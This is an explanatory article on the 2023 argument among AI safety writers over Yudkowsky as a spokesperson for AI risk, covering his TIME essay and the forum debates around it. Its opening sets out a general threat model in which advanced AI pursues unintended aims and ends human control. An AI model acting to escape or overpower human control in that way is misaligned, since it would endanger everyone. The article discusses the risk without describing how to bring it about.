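# The 2023 argument in the AI safety community over who should speak for AI risk

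## The people, forums and earlier disputes behind the argument

Existential risk from artificial intelligence, usually shortened to AI risk, is the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future. Most arguments for taking it seriously start from alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. If companies build systems more capable than people before anyone has solved that problem, the systems may pursue aims that nobody chose, and humans may be unable to stop them. In 2023 this worry spread from specialist websites to podcasts, newspapers and government briefings, and the people who had held it longest began to argue about who should explain it to the public. Much of the argument concerned Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who had been warning about AI risk for about two decades.

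People in this circle often state their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These estimates vary enormously, even among people who agree that the risk is serious. A profile in TIME (2023) gave Yudkowsky's as 99%. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), by Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, put the risk this century in the low to middle single digits and described even that as extremely high. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 4% will want different things said in public from someone who thinks it is 99%, and this difference causes much of what looks like a quarrel over tone.

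### The community and its institutions

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, campaigners and forum writers who work on or worry about AI risk. It has no leadership that can appoint a spokesperson. At the start of 2023 it was tiny compared with the AI industry. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post from early that year, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had about seven of its roughly 400 staff on its scalable alignment team.

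Two websites hosted most of the community's internal debate. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009, became the home of the rationalists, who share an interest in how to reason well and, very often, a fear of AI. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many effective altruists concluded that preventing human extinction was among the best uses of money, and the movement became a large source of funds and recruits for AI safety.

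The oldest organisation involved in the argument is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky set up in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, tells its history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The founders first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as they could, assuming that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly worked on building communities, including the rationalists. So LessWrong was never a neutral venue on AI risk. One user, commenting on a *Transcript* of a Yudkowsky question session, recalled that the site began as his effort to raise a cohort of people able to recognise the danger from AI, to which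 another replied that Yudkowsky was "the founder, not a divinely inspired prophet".

These bodies overlap heavily. MIRI published its strategy update on both forums, and Garfinkel's 2022 post went up on the EA Forum with a link on LessWrong. They also shared funders. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, was the field's largest funder and had made grants to MIRI. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another big donor until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. An outsider had little reason to distinguish a rationalist from an effective altruist or a MIRI employee, and could attribute what one of them said on television to all of them.

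### Yudkowsky and "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky attended neither high school nor college. TIME nevertheless described him as a founder of the field of alignment, and Garfinkel, in a piece criticising Yudkowsky, named him and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the two people most responsible for developing and popularising the worry about AI. Garfinkel also thought that some people dismissed Yudkowsky too quickly for his lack of credentials, while others overrated him. He had encountered the view that Yudkowsky was virtually the only person able to think clearly about alignment.

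On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing that MIRI had adopted a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and was barely going to try, so people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the odds of survival, p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival. A project earns one unit of dignity each time it doubles those odds. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 counts for about as much as raising it from one in three to one in two, so a person who believes the situation is nearly hopeless still has a reason to keep working.

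The April Fools' Day date caused confusion. TIME later reported the change of mission as fact and said it was no April Fools' joke. A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI had explained in the comments, with his approval, that the title and the closing question were jokes and the pessimism was sincere. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and its researchers' estimates of that risk varied. In a survey the year before, five of them gave probabilities of an AI catastrophe ranging from 66% to 98%.

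Two months later, Yudkowsky set out more of his reasoning in *AGI Ruin*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of ability of a human mind.) He thought ordinary science could solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he argued that engineers normally learn by failing, and that with a sufficiently powerful AI they would have to succeed on the first attempt that mattered.

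Some readers who accepted the bleak forecast disliked the slogan. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a LessWrong user agreed to suppose that humanity was very likely doomed and that the right course was to maximise the odds of survival, but found the phrase depressing and unlikely to help anyone do so. (A card player's "outs" are the cards that could still win a losing hand.)

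Others worried about how it would look to outsiders. A commenter with some experience of public relations wrote that radical honesty counts for little outside the rationalist community, and that Yudkowsky, though talented, was terrible at PR. The commenter's brother had decided not to worry about AI because he thought Yudkowsky was an alarmist and the people around him were something like a cult. The commenter also mentioned someone with great cultural influence who had lost interest after hearing that the rationalists had links to the far right. Another reader answered that without Yudkowsky, far fewer people would believe in the problem at all. Somebody proposed hiring PR professionals, and somebody else objected that a community devoted to honesty could not accept a department standing between what its members believed and what they said. The commenter's evidence was anecdotal and nobody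 could check the claim about Yudkowsky's influence, but the thread already contained most of the positions people took in 2023.

In the same post, Yudkowsky advised readers not to go through the streets wailing about doom, because it would associate what he saw as a true belief with people who cannot control their emotions. He refused just as firmly to pretend that things were fine to keep anyone calm.

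### The 2022 dispute over deference

Garfinkel wrote most of his post in response to "Death with Dignity" and published it on the EA Forum in June 2022. He criticized deference, the habit of adopting a respected person's estimate without working through the reasons for it. He accepted that newcomers have to defer to somebody, and that Yudkowsky had never asked them to choose him, but argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other clever person who had spent a long time on the subject. He thought too high a p(doom) would lead the community to neglect other dangers, make its members anxious, and give it the reputation of a cult.

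Garfinkel based his argument on Yudkowsky's past forecasts. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected world-changing nanotechnology no later than 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build a transhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a handful of programmers finding a few deep insights and using modest computers to produce a program that would rewrite itself and rapidly outgrow everyone. AI has since advanced through enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Garfinkel counted as evidence against that picture. Garfinkel added two cases in which he thought Yudkowsky had overrated an argument for AI risk, and complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly reckoned with such mistakes. He acknowledged from the start that his examples were "cherry-picked".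 To those who objected that they were old, he replied that only old forecasts have had time to fail unambiguously.

The longest rebuttal came from an AI researcher who agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought the conclusion plainly false. The researcher argued that people who make no bold claims avoid an embarrassing record, while anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed one. On this view, people should look to pioneers for guidance on which ideas deserve attention, and the exact probabilities matter less. Garfinkel replied that the community already took AI risk seriously and now had to decide whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

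Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, worked out in the same thread how the choice would affect funding. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 99.99%, which he took to be about Yudkowsky's view, then work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic matters only in the 1 in 10,000 cases where no AI catastrophe happens. Shah's own figure was below 50%, which would leave the same work with more than half its value. A funder using Yudkowsky's number would therefore value that work thousands of times less than one using Shah's.

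The researcher replied with another calculation, about the value of funding Yudkowsky's own research. Suppose this value depends on a few claims to which Yudkowsky gives 90% and everybody else 10%. Halving his figure to correct for overconfidence and giving the result 30% of the weight produces an estimate of 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205. That is about double the estimate without him, and a factor of two seldom changes a grant decision in a field this uncertain. Both calculations are valid on their own assumptions. They differ on whether people accept his number as stated or discount it first, and Garfinkel feared that newcomers were accepting it as stated.

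Garfinkel later posted a long reflection on what he had got wrong. He wrote that his central thesis was "importantly under-supported" because he had shown marks against Yudkowsky without weighing them against Yudkowsky's originality and long study. He thought he should have either defended the thesis or offered the post simply as some evidence, and should have explained how he found the examples. Some years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists and formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record, and he then wrote down the cases that came to mind first. He now thought he might have to remove one of his two examples of weak arguments.

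He stood by his other points. "Death with Dignity" had caused a stir without offering a substantial new argument, which he took as a sign that people were responding to who had written it. A critic had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, and he rejected the comparison because few teenagers found an organisation and spend years on it because of an essay. He thought Yudkowsky had probably done the world a lot of good, but that this was no reason to trust his probabilities. These points survive the corrections, including the one about nanotechnology, though examples chosen in this way can show a tendency but not how large it is. The dispute was also about what insiders should believe, and a bad forecaster may still be good at getting outsiders to listen.

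### Going public

By his own account, Yudkowsky had not planned to become the face of anything. MIRI's leaders had judged at the end of 2020 that the research push they began in 2017 had largely failed. He no longer thought that anyone would learn to build powerful AI safely in time, so he decided to focus on telling people not to build it. He began with the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, which released *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) on 20 February. He told TIME that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void, and people listened instead", so he "doubled down". In the follow-up session, the hosts asked him why he carried on without hope. He replied that there was nothing else to do but pursue his mediocre ideas until the world ended.

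The main events of the following months, with those just before, run as follows.

- **11 November 2022:** FTX files for bankruptcy.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **20 February 2023:** Bankless publishes its interview with Yudkowsky.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, a markedly stronger model.
- **29 March 2023:** TIME publishes an article by Yudkowsky calling for a halt to the development of powerful AI.
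- **6 April 2023:** The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel puts out a four-hour conversation with him, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023).
- **April 2023:** Yudkowsky speaks at the TED conference in Vancouver.
- **1 May 2023:** News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has left Google and wants to speak freely about the dangers.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign it, along with hundreds of scientists.
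- **September 2023:** TIME includes Yudkowsky in its list of the hundred most influential people in AI.
- **1–2 November 2023:** The British government holds an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

During the same year, MIRI began to prioritize policy and public communication over research. Its staff had not expected a reception like the one Bourgon describes from a US Senate forum, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking those present for their p(doom) while senators took notes.

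### Three questions

The people in this argument were often answering different questions. One was whether Yudkowsky was a good messenger. In principle, that is a factual question about whether audiences come away from hearing him more worried, less worried or merely put off, and the answer may vary by audience. Disagreeing with his reasoning does not settle it. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* appeared soon after the Bankless interview and rebutted his case that alignment is very hard, but a reader could accept all of it and still think him an excellent publicist.

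Someone can think Yudkowsky is a poor messenger without having a replacement to suggest. Who would be better depends on the audience, since a senator's adviser and a podcast listener may trust different people. It also depends on whether a better person exists and is willing to do it.

The argument also raised the question of whether anyone was entitled to decide who spoke for AI risk. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong writer, put a similar question to MIRI in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. He thought it right for people to report honestly what they believed, but he suspected that MIRI was overconfident about how hard alignment is. He warned that an organisation that broadcasts a mistaken view on a large scale could discredit everybody who wants a pause in AI development. A MIRI employee answered that the institute says what it believes and ought to lose credibility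 if it turns out wrong. That is a fair rule for MIRI's own reputation, but Dai was worried about the reputations of other people, who had not agreed to share the loss of credibility. Nobody in the community had the authority to make MIRI speak differently on their behalf, and many members thought that nobody should.

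## The TIME article of March 2023 and the first split over its author

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter to the AI industry. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. If the industry could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. It said the pause was not meant to stop AI development in general, and ended by looking forward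 to a long "AI summer" in which everyone would enjoy what the laboratories had already built.

People with very different worries could sign the letter. It listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of control over civilisation, and cited both Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and critics of existing language models. On 29 March Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The institute's website later showed 31,810 signatures. The website dates the letter 22 March, but Yudkowsky wrote on 29 March that it had been published that day.

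### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky's reply appeared in TIME on the same date. He thought a six-month pause was better than none and respected the people who had signed the letter, but he did not sign it because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built an AI smarter than humans under anything like present conditions, literally everyone on Earth would die. Getting from the first idea of AI to current systems had taken more than sixty years, and he thought making a superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He also quoted an email from his partner about a little girl, Nina, who had just lost a tooth, and wrote about the grief of thinking that she would not get the chance to grow up.

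He then set out what he thought survival required. Governments would ban large new training runs everywhere and indefinitely, with no exception for their own militaries. They would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. They would track every GPU sold and make agreements to stop the work from moving abroad. If the United States went first, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage.

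The next part of the article caused the controversy. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that "allied nuclear countries are willing to run some ..." to reduce the danger from large training runs.

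Yudkowsky was proposing that states use force, and only to uphold a moratorium that a group of states had already adopted. He did not call for an attack on any data centre that existed in 2023, and he gave private citizens no part in enforcement. But his proposal went beyond ordinary treaty enforcement, because the target would belong to a country that had never signed. The airstrike comes at the end of his list of measures, and he later called the whole policy a last resort. He did not describe the negotiations or sanctions that might come before a strike, though some of his defenders assumed them.

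### The paraphrases and his clarification

Press summaries were harsher. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". The headline has some basis, since he had ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war, but his article does not call for threatening to use nuclear weapons. Futurism reported that he wanted to shut everything down "by any means necessary", a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage by individuals, which he had not suggested.

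Other critics accused him of calling for violence, and on 30 March he answered them on Twitter. He wrote that all law rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail, and that an effective treaty may lead to war or to sanctions that starve families. He said he had learned from George Orwell and Robert Heinlein that a writer should admit such consequences, and that he had been frank about them to help anyone who wanted to argue that they outweighed the treaty's benefits. But he thought "violence" was the wrong word for lawful force, since people who say they oppose violence do not usually mean that nobody may punch a mugger.

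The next day he clarified that the allies should be ready to destroy such a data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the other side, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the allies to announce their position well in advance, so that no government would gamble on them backing down. He agreed with his critics that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that declaring an intention to strike an outsider would be "extraordinary". He cited one precedent, Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He did not expect anyone to adopt the policy.

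Yudkowsky said that readers thought he had called for nuclear strikes because other people had told them to see that in the article. This explains at most some of the misreading. An EA Forum commenter defending him against that charge wrote that the response Yudkowsky had in mind might plausibly include nuclear strikes, and withdrew this after a correction from Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI. A LessWrong user who reposted Yudkowsky's clarification suspected that several readers there had got the same impression on their own. Yudkowsky had written about airstrikes and nuclear exchange in consecutive paragraphs without explaining who would fire the missiles. TIME's profile that September erred in his favour. It described agreements that would permit airstrikes "in the case of violations", which leaves out strikes on countries that had not signed.

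### Would it alienate readers?

Late on 29 March, the EA Forum user jacquesthibs (2023) posted extracts from the article in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. A few hours later he added that the article worried him. He did not think the proposal would work, and he expected its failure to damage the community's credibility with people who cared about alignment but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. He was also less convinced of doom than Yudkowsky and less cynical about the leading companies. "I expect this will just alienate people," he wrote. He thought it might be more persuasive to push for faster alignment research than to antagonise everyone who used AI.

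A commenter called lilly disagreed, saying that the response on Twitter looked fine so far and that their own friends and family outside effective altruism had become noticeably more worried about AI in recent months. lilly added that the pause letter had attracted people from outside the usual circle, including a prominent signatory who openly criticised effective altruism. lilly also argued that anyone who had tried ChatGPT could see why a powerful technology that nobody really understood, improving quickly and with little regulation, might be dangerous.

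jacquesthibs replied with links to 19 hostile tweets from 16 accounts, in case his Twitter feed differed from lilly's. lilly searched Twitter for the article, sorted the results by date and still thought the hostile tweets were a minority. Neither gave a total, so it is unclear whether the hostile tweets were typical. They were also thinking of different readers. jacquesthibs was worried about potential allies who worked on AI or were enthusiastic about it, while lilly was thinking of people like their own parents, who might find the article sensible and rather frightening.

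One AI developer in the thread, TeddyW, did take offence. Yudkowsky had written that many researchers believed they were heading for catastrophe and carried on because others would continue without them. "We are not the monsters that Yudkowsky makes us out to be," TeddyW replied. Bensinger said he knew from experience that many such researchers existed. Another commenter, Linch, said they had never met anyone working on AGI who put the risk above 50%, but often talked to people at companies like OpenAI and DeepMind who put it between 0.1% and 10%. Linch saw little moral difference between the two groups, but most people would see one, and Yudkowsky had described the more pessimistic group. TeddyW's reply supports the fear that the article would offend people in the industry, though TeddyW may never have been a potential ally.

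### Four friends

lilly then tried to find out how outsiders reacted, and sent the article to four friends. lilly considered them smart and reasonable, and none of them was involved in effective altruism, worked on AI or lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. lilly admitted that they did not represent TIME's readership but thought they might resemble the people effective altruists hoped to reach. Only one had ever discussed AI risk with lilly before. lilly wrote up their answers and showed them the summary before posting it.

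- **The first friend** found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took seriously that experts thought it possible, and wanted development slowed drastically until safety measures were in place.
- **The second** agreed that something so powerful, fast-moving and poorly understood was dangerous and needed safeguards. But this friend found the article overwrought and saw gaps in the argument, such as why an AI would want the atoms in human bodies. It brought to mind Descartes' attempt to prove the existence of God by pure logic.
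- **The third** found the article hard to argue with and thought it obvious that people should slow down. This friend compared disagreeing with Yudkowsky to an anti-vaxxer arguing with a virologist.
- **The fourth** thought Yudkowsky knew vastly more about the subject but found his tone a little over the top, and also saw missing steps. This friend still expected AI to improve the world, but wanted more safeguards, given that there were almost none.

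All four friends wanted more caution, and two complained about the tone or the drama. Three deferred to Yudkowsky or to experts in general, so they do not seem to have considered his lack of formal qualifications, which worried people inside the community. None of the summaries mentions the airstrikes. The friends may not have minded them, or the subject may not have come up.

Some readers praised lilly for asking. One, Wil Perkins, thought nobody should show the article to outsiders, because it could turn them against effective altruism. lilly answered that TIME had a print readership of 1.6 million and that Yudkowsky had not mentioned effective altruism.

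The test was worth doing, but it is weak evidence. lilly had already argued that the article would not alienate people, and then chose the readers and summarised their answers. Friends tend to be polite and often share each other's outlook. lilly did not ask for their views before they read the article, so we can't tell whether it changed their minds, and lilly's circle had already been getting more worried for months. No one showed them a calmer article, or the same one under another name, so the test can't separate Yudkowsky's effect as a messenger from the effect of what the article said.

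A sample of four is also too small. If a third of all readers were so put off that they dismissed the danger, four readers picked at random would still include none of them about one time in five, since (2/3)⁴ is roughly 0.20. If half reacted that way, it would happen one time in sixteen. The friends' reactions do show that a thoughtful outsider could dislike the article's style and accept its main point, which some of the worried commenters seemed to doubt.

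### The White House

By 31 March the article had come up at a White House press briefing, which TIME also mentioned in its profile. Greg Colbourn, a commenter who had cried after reading the article, said the clip of the briefing was like something out of *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians and television hosts fail to take a comet seriously, and hoped that this time people would heed the warning. That day another commenter confirmed that Jeff Bezos had begun to follow Yudkowsky on Twitter.

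These events made jacquesthibs less sure of his prediction. About a day after writing that the article would just alienate people, he said that things had "blown up way more than I expected" and that he was beginning to see a path to much more investment in alignment, though it could go in any direction. A mention at a briefing and a new follower show that the article reached powerful people, but not what those people thought of it. A journalist may bring up a prediction of universal death because it is alarming or because it sounds absurd.

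### Frankness and fearmongering

A commenter called titotal thought Yudkowsky's proposals would get everyone else who worried about AI labelled as luddites and "fearmongerers", especially if years or decades went by without an apocalypse. Brian Tomasik was more favourable. He thought public alarm was the most plausible way to slow AI down, even if it angered the companies, but he also mentioned the boy who cried wolf, since people might ignore the next warning if nothing very bad happened for a few years.

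RobertM, another user, answered titotal that this was an unproven claim about public relations and had little to do with whether Yudkowsky was right. He also disliked the underlying idea that people should optimise for how others see them instead of saying what they believe. Bensinger defended the article on similar grounds, arguing that anybody who considered AGI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, as many effective altruists did, ought to treat its spread roughly as governments treat nuclear proliferation. On this view, the only unusual thing Yudkowsky had done was to spell out what that meant. NickLaing added that somebody who believes in a 99% chance of doom cannot honestly recommend only a bit more alignment research, and that extreme voices may win support for moderate ones. Researchers have studied this "radical flank" effect in other movements.

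The appeal to honesty answers the complaint that Yudkowsky should have kept quiet about force, but not titotal's practical point, because an honest warning can still discredit other people if it turns out to be wrong or has not come true yet. Another commenter feared that if advocates pushed the most extreme story about AI, some believers would attack GPU clusters or the people who worked on them, and would discredit AI safety altogether. Daniel_Eth thought this was overconfident. He agreed that such talk probably made AI workers a little less safe, but did not think that was a reason to give up serious public discussion of the risk.

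### Objections to the policy

Much of the thread debated Yudkowsky's proposal rather than publicity. David Mathers objected that bombing countries that had not signed a treaty did not count as enforcing it, and that Bensinger's phrase "treaties with teeth" obscured that Yudkowsky was proposing war. Daniel_Eth replied that a country that ignored the convention banning biological weapons might also face military action, even if it had not signed. He expected diplomacy and then economic sanctions to come first, and thought small countries would probably give way.

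Someone else pointed out that Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007 without starting a war. Jason noted that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. Colbourn suggested that a "rogue" data centre might belong to terrorists. Jason answered that it would still be on some state's territory, and that nobody was likely to build AGI there unless that state allowed it.

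A user called justsaying objected most bluntly, arguing that the plan made sense for somebody who put the chance of doom above 99%, but that for anyone below 20%, which justsaying thought included most AI experts, it was "absolutely insane" for the United States to risk nuclear war by bombing data centres in China. justsaying also feared AGI and supported negotiating treaties, but expected this strategy to kill everyone sooner and more surely. Bensinger replied that even a 15% risk of extinction would make AGI much more frightening than nuclear war. RobertM had made a similar claim about a 10–20% risk and told titotal to do the calculation.

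If the threat of airstrikes raises the chance of nuclear war by *n* and lowers the chance of extinction by AI by *a*, and extinction is *k* times as bad as nuclear war, then the policy is worth having when *k* × *a* is greater than *n*. If *n* is ten percentage points and the two disasters are equally bad, the policy must remove more than ten points of extinction risk. Someone who puts that risk at 99% may believe the policy would remove fifty points, and so should support it. Someone who puts it at 5% should reject the policy, because it cannot remove more than five points however well the moratorium works. But if extinction is ten times as bad, because nuclear war would leave survivors who could rebuild, the second person should accept the policy if it removes more than one point.

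Besides *p(doom)*, settling the matter depends on how much worse extinction is than nuclear war, how likely a strike is to start a nuclear war, and whether the moratorium would hold. justsaying asked Bensinger to estimate the chance of a large nuclear war after an attack on a Chinese data centre and the share of AI risk the strategy would remove. Bensinger did not answer in the thread.

A week later Devin Kalish, who was fairly comfortable with the article, wished more critics would point out that Yudkowsky relied on the difference between lawful and unlawful force without explaining which countries would have to sign the treaty before their threats became lawful. Kalish asked whether NATO could threaten China if it alone adopted the treaty, and whether NATO and China could threaten Russia if China joined. He admitted that everybody is confused about legitimate force between states. Still,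 Yudkowsky's answer to the charge of violence depends on this distinction, which is much clearer for a city council, Yudkowsky's example, than for a military alliance.

### How much of this was about Yudkowsky?

Some critics objected to the policy the article proposed and had little or no complaint about Yudkowsky as its author. The objections from Mathers and justsaying would have applied equally if a retired general or a famous computer scientist had written it. After RobertM's criticism, titotal conceded that there was nothing wrong with Yudkowsky writing the article, given his beliefs, and that the problem was the proposals themselves. One LessWrong commenter would not support bombing data centres, even with a legal framework for it, but sympathised with Yudkowsky for stating plainly what a treaty would involve.

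Some objections did depend on who Yudkowsky was. Perkins feared that newcomers would think less of effective altruism, which makes sense only if they connect him with the movement. Mathers argued that people who know their estimate is far from most experts' should be careful about acting on it, though he accepted that making recommendations to governments is much less dangerous, since governments will also hear from other experts. Other people complained about the writing, either its tone or the fact that it mentioned airstrikes and nuclear war so close together. A better editor might have dealt with some of these complaints without replacing the author. Few people asked for a different spokesperson, and one commenter thought a common message was neither likely nor desirable.

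The policy and the messenger were still hard to separate, because Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk led to both his proposal and much of his tone. A calmer speaker who agreed with him would have had to defend the airstrikes politely or leave them out, and his defenders considered leaving them out dishonest. A speaker who put the risk at 5% would probably have signed the pause letter and proposed something milder. Many of his critics in March 2023 would have considered another messenger better only if that person also wanted a different policy.

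## Forum posts asking Yudkowsky to change his manner or stop appearing

In the weeks after the TIME article, several LessWrong users began discussing Yudkowsky himself rather than the airstrikes he had proposed. One published a post whose title began "Does anyone know how to explain to Yudkowsky why he needs to", with a link to a tweet that made a similar complaint. In effect, the user was asking how to make Yudkowsky see that he was doing something obviously bad, so that he would either stop or go away. Neither the post nor the tweet explained what the bad thing was.

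The author gave a reason only when a commenter asked for one, answering that Yudkowsky was "burning respectability that those who are actually making progress on his worries need". The author said that Yudkowsky misjudged how people communicate, used sentences whose meaning changed if a listener took them even slightly wrong, and then blamed the listener. The TIME article gives the charge some support, since Yudkowsky had blamed other people when readers thought he wanted nuclear strikes.

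On 29 April Kross (2023), in *No, You Need to Write Clearer*, complained that a reader had to dig through the comments to find this out. Kross argued that alignment researchers share too few assumptions to leave things unsaid. Biologists can tell a creationist to read a textbook, but alignment has no agreed textbook. Kross said writers therefore had to spell out every step, explain each idea in several ways and assume their readers knew very little.

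The original poster replied that the post had been a request for help in putting an observation into words, and that plenty of other people had noticed the same thing about the effect of Yudkowsky's communication. Another user objected to calling somebody a fool in public without being able to say why, and the poster partly accepted the objection. Kross added a note on 2 May admitting that the article had problems with clarity. A reader who taught college freshmen found it clearer than most of LessWrong but "still a slog".

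Some commenters applied the advice to Yudkowsky himself. One had listened to his interviews with Lex Fridman and Dwarkesh Patel, and thought that by the end of each the host was confused and the two could hardly stand each other. The commenter also thought Yudkowsky tried to demoralise people who disagreed with him, and argued that someone who predicts human extinction and wants recruits must explain his views well.

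The reply was more tolerant. Its writer agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, that his arguments were often sloppy, and that he should probably avoid saying crazy-sounding things that people could easily misunderstand. But the writer also argued that clear writing takes time, that researchers can reasonably write for colleagues who share their premises, and that a change of style was not obviously the most important thing to ask of Yudkowsky. Another person doubted that longer explanations would help at all, because outsiders seldom read them carefully, and recommended short pieces that suit a particular audience and address its emotional objections in advance. That seems better advice for a podcast guest than Kross's proposal.

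### How one speaker could harm the others

The one-sentence remark about respectability left most of its argument unstated. The full argument depends on something like the following chain of events.

1. A listener hears Yudkowsky and finds him confusing, rude or strange.
2. The listener dismisses the danger along with him, perhaps assuming that a serious problem would have a more credible advocate.
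3. The same listener later meets an alignment researcher and takes this person for one of Yudkowsky's followers.
4. The researcher loses something as a result, such as a grant or a meeting with an official.

Some people in these threads said they reacted badly to Yudkowsky, though posters didn't always agree about what they had seen. One LessWrong user told others to notice how oddly he talked. Another, who had watched him several times, including on Bankless, saw nothing odd about it.

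There was little evidence that people put off by Yudkowsky's manner go on to dismiss the danger. The best example was a commenter's brother, mentioned in the 2022 thread on "Death with Dignity", but this was a second-hand account of one person. Two friends of lilly's disliked the tone or drama of the TIME article and still wanted more caution.

The critics gave no specific evidence for the last two steps of their argument. Nobody in these discussions named a researcher who had lost a grant, a job or a chance to be heard because of Yudkowsky. Such losses would be hard to see, since an official who declines a meeting rarely explains why. But these steps most needed an example, because the complaint was that he was damaging the respectability other people needed. Hundreds of scientists signed a public warning about extinction two months after the TIME article, so he had not made the subject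 too disreputable for scientists to discuss publicly, though perhaps more would have signed without him.

The size of the harm also depends on how many listeners carry their dislike of Yudkowsky over to other researchers. To use invented figures, if half of an audience dislikes him, a fifth of those people dismiss the danger because of him, and a fifth of those hold it against a researcher they meet later, then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2% of the audience, reach the last step. In this example, he annoys half of his listeners but does little damage to his colleagues. That damage could still matter, because 2% of an audience of 100,000 is 2,000 people, and a few of them may award grants or draft laws. A full account would subtract the harm from whatever he gains by persuading the rest.

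The closest thing to a measurement in any of these threads was about word choice. A LessWrong user linked to a 2021 video in which a political commentator explained why he used soft language. YouTube shows creators what share of viewers is still watching at each second. His was usually about 90%, but sometimes it dropped suddenly to 70% or below, and whenever he checked that moment he found an emotionally charged word. He also cited a poll in which 63% of Americans supported teaching children about the lingering effects of slavery, but only 49% of the same respondents accepted teaching critical race theory.

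The two poll questions covered slightly different subjects, so viewers may have left because the subject changed rather than because of the charged word that came with it. Even if the commentator was right, he had found only a reason to change a speaker's wording, and several of Yudkowsky's critics wanted more than that.

### The reposted dialogue

Shortly after the TIME article, a LessWrong user reposted the text of a dialogue from the blog of someone who had spent their twenties among the rationalists and had since left the community. The dialogue divided the writer's feelings about Yudkowsky among three voices called red, blue and yellow. The user asked readers not to comment on the original, out of respect for the writer's wish to keep a distance.

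Red was exhausted and angry, and thought people were wrong to debate the airstrikes at face value because the proposal conveyed only despair. Blue was angry about tactics, and thought the article would make people either laugh at Yudkowsky or start hoarding GPUs. In Blue's view, Yudkowsky had never tried to learn how to persuade ordinary people. Blue also pointed out that Yudkowsky's instructions to shut down the large GPU clusters lacked a subject, so nobody could tell who was supposed to do it. Blue thought the plan required extreme distrust of anyone who owned a GPU and complete trust that governments would use force only against rogue data centres. Blue wished that Yudkowsky's inner circle would push him into a quiet retirement.

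Yellow kept interrupting to say that none of this was a counterargument, and that sooner or later they would have to decide what they believed. Eventually yellow asked who everybody should listen to if not Yudkowsky. Red had no idea, and said that this was the point. Red thought Yudkowsky's mistake was to expect a lone genius to solve the problem, as in his fan novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Red believed that nobody was clever enough to work out what to do alone and that people would have to do it together.

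This doesn't settle who should go on television, since even a group that reasons together has to send someone. But yellow's interruptions exposed a weakness in many of the complaints. Yudkowsky could embarrass people and still be right, and anyone who believed him would have to find a better way to say the same thing.

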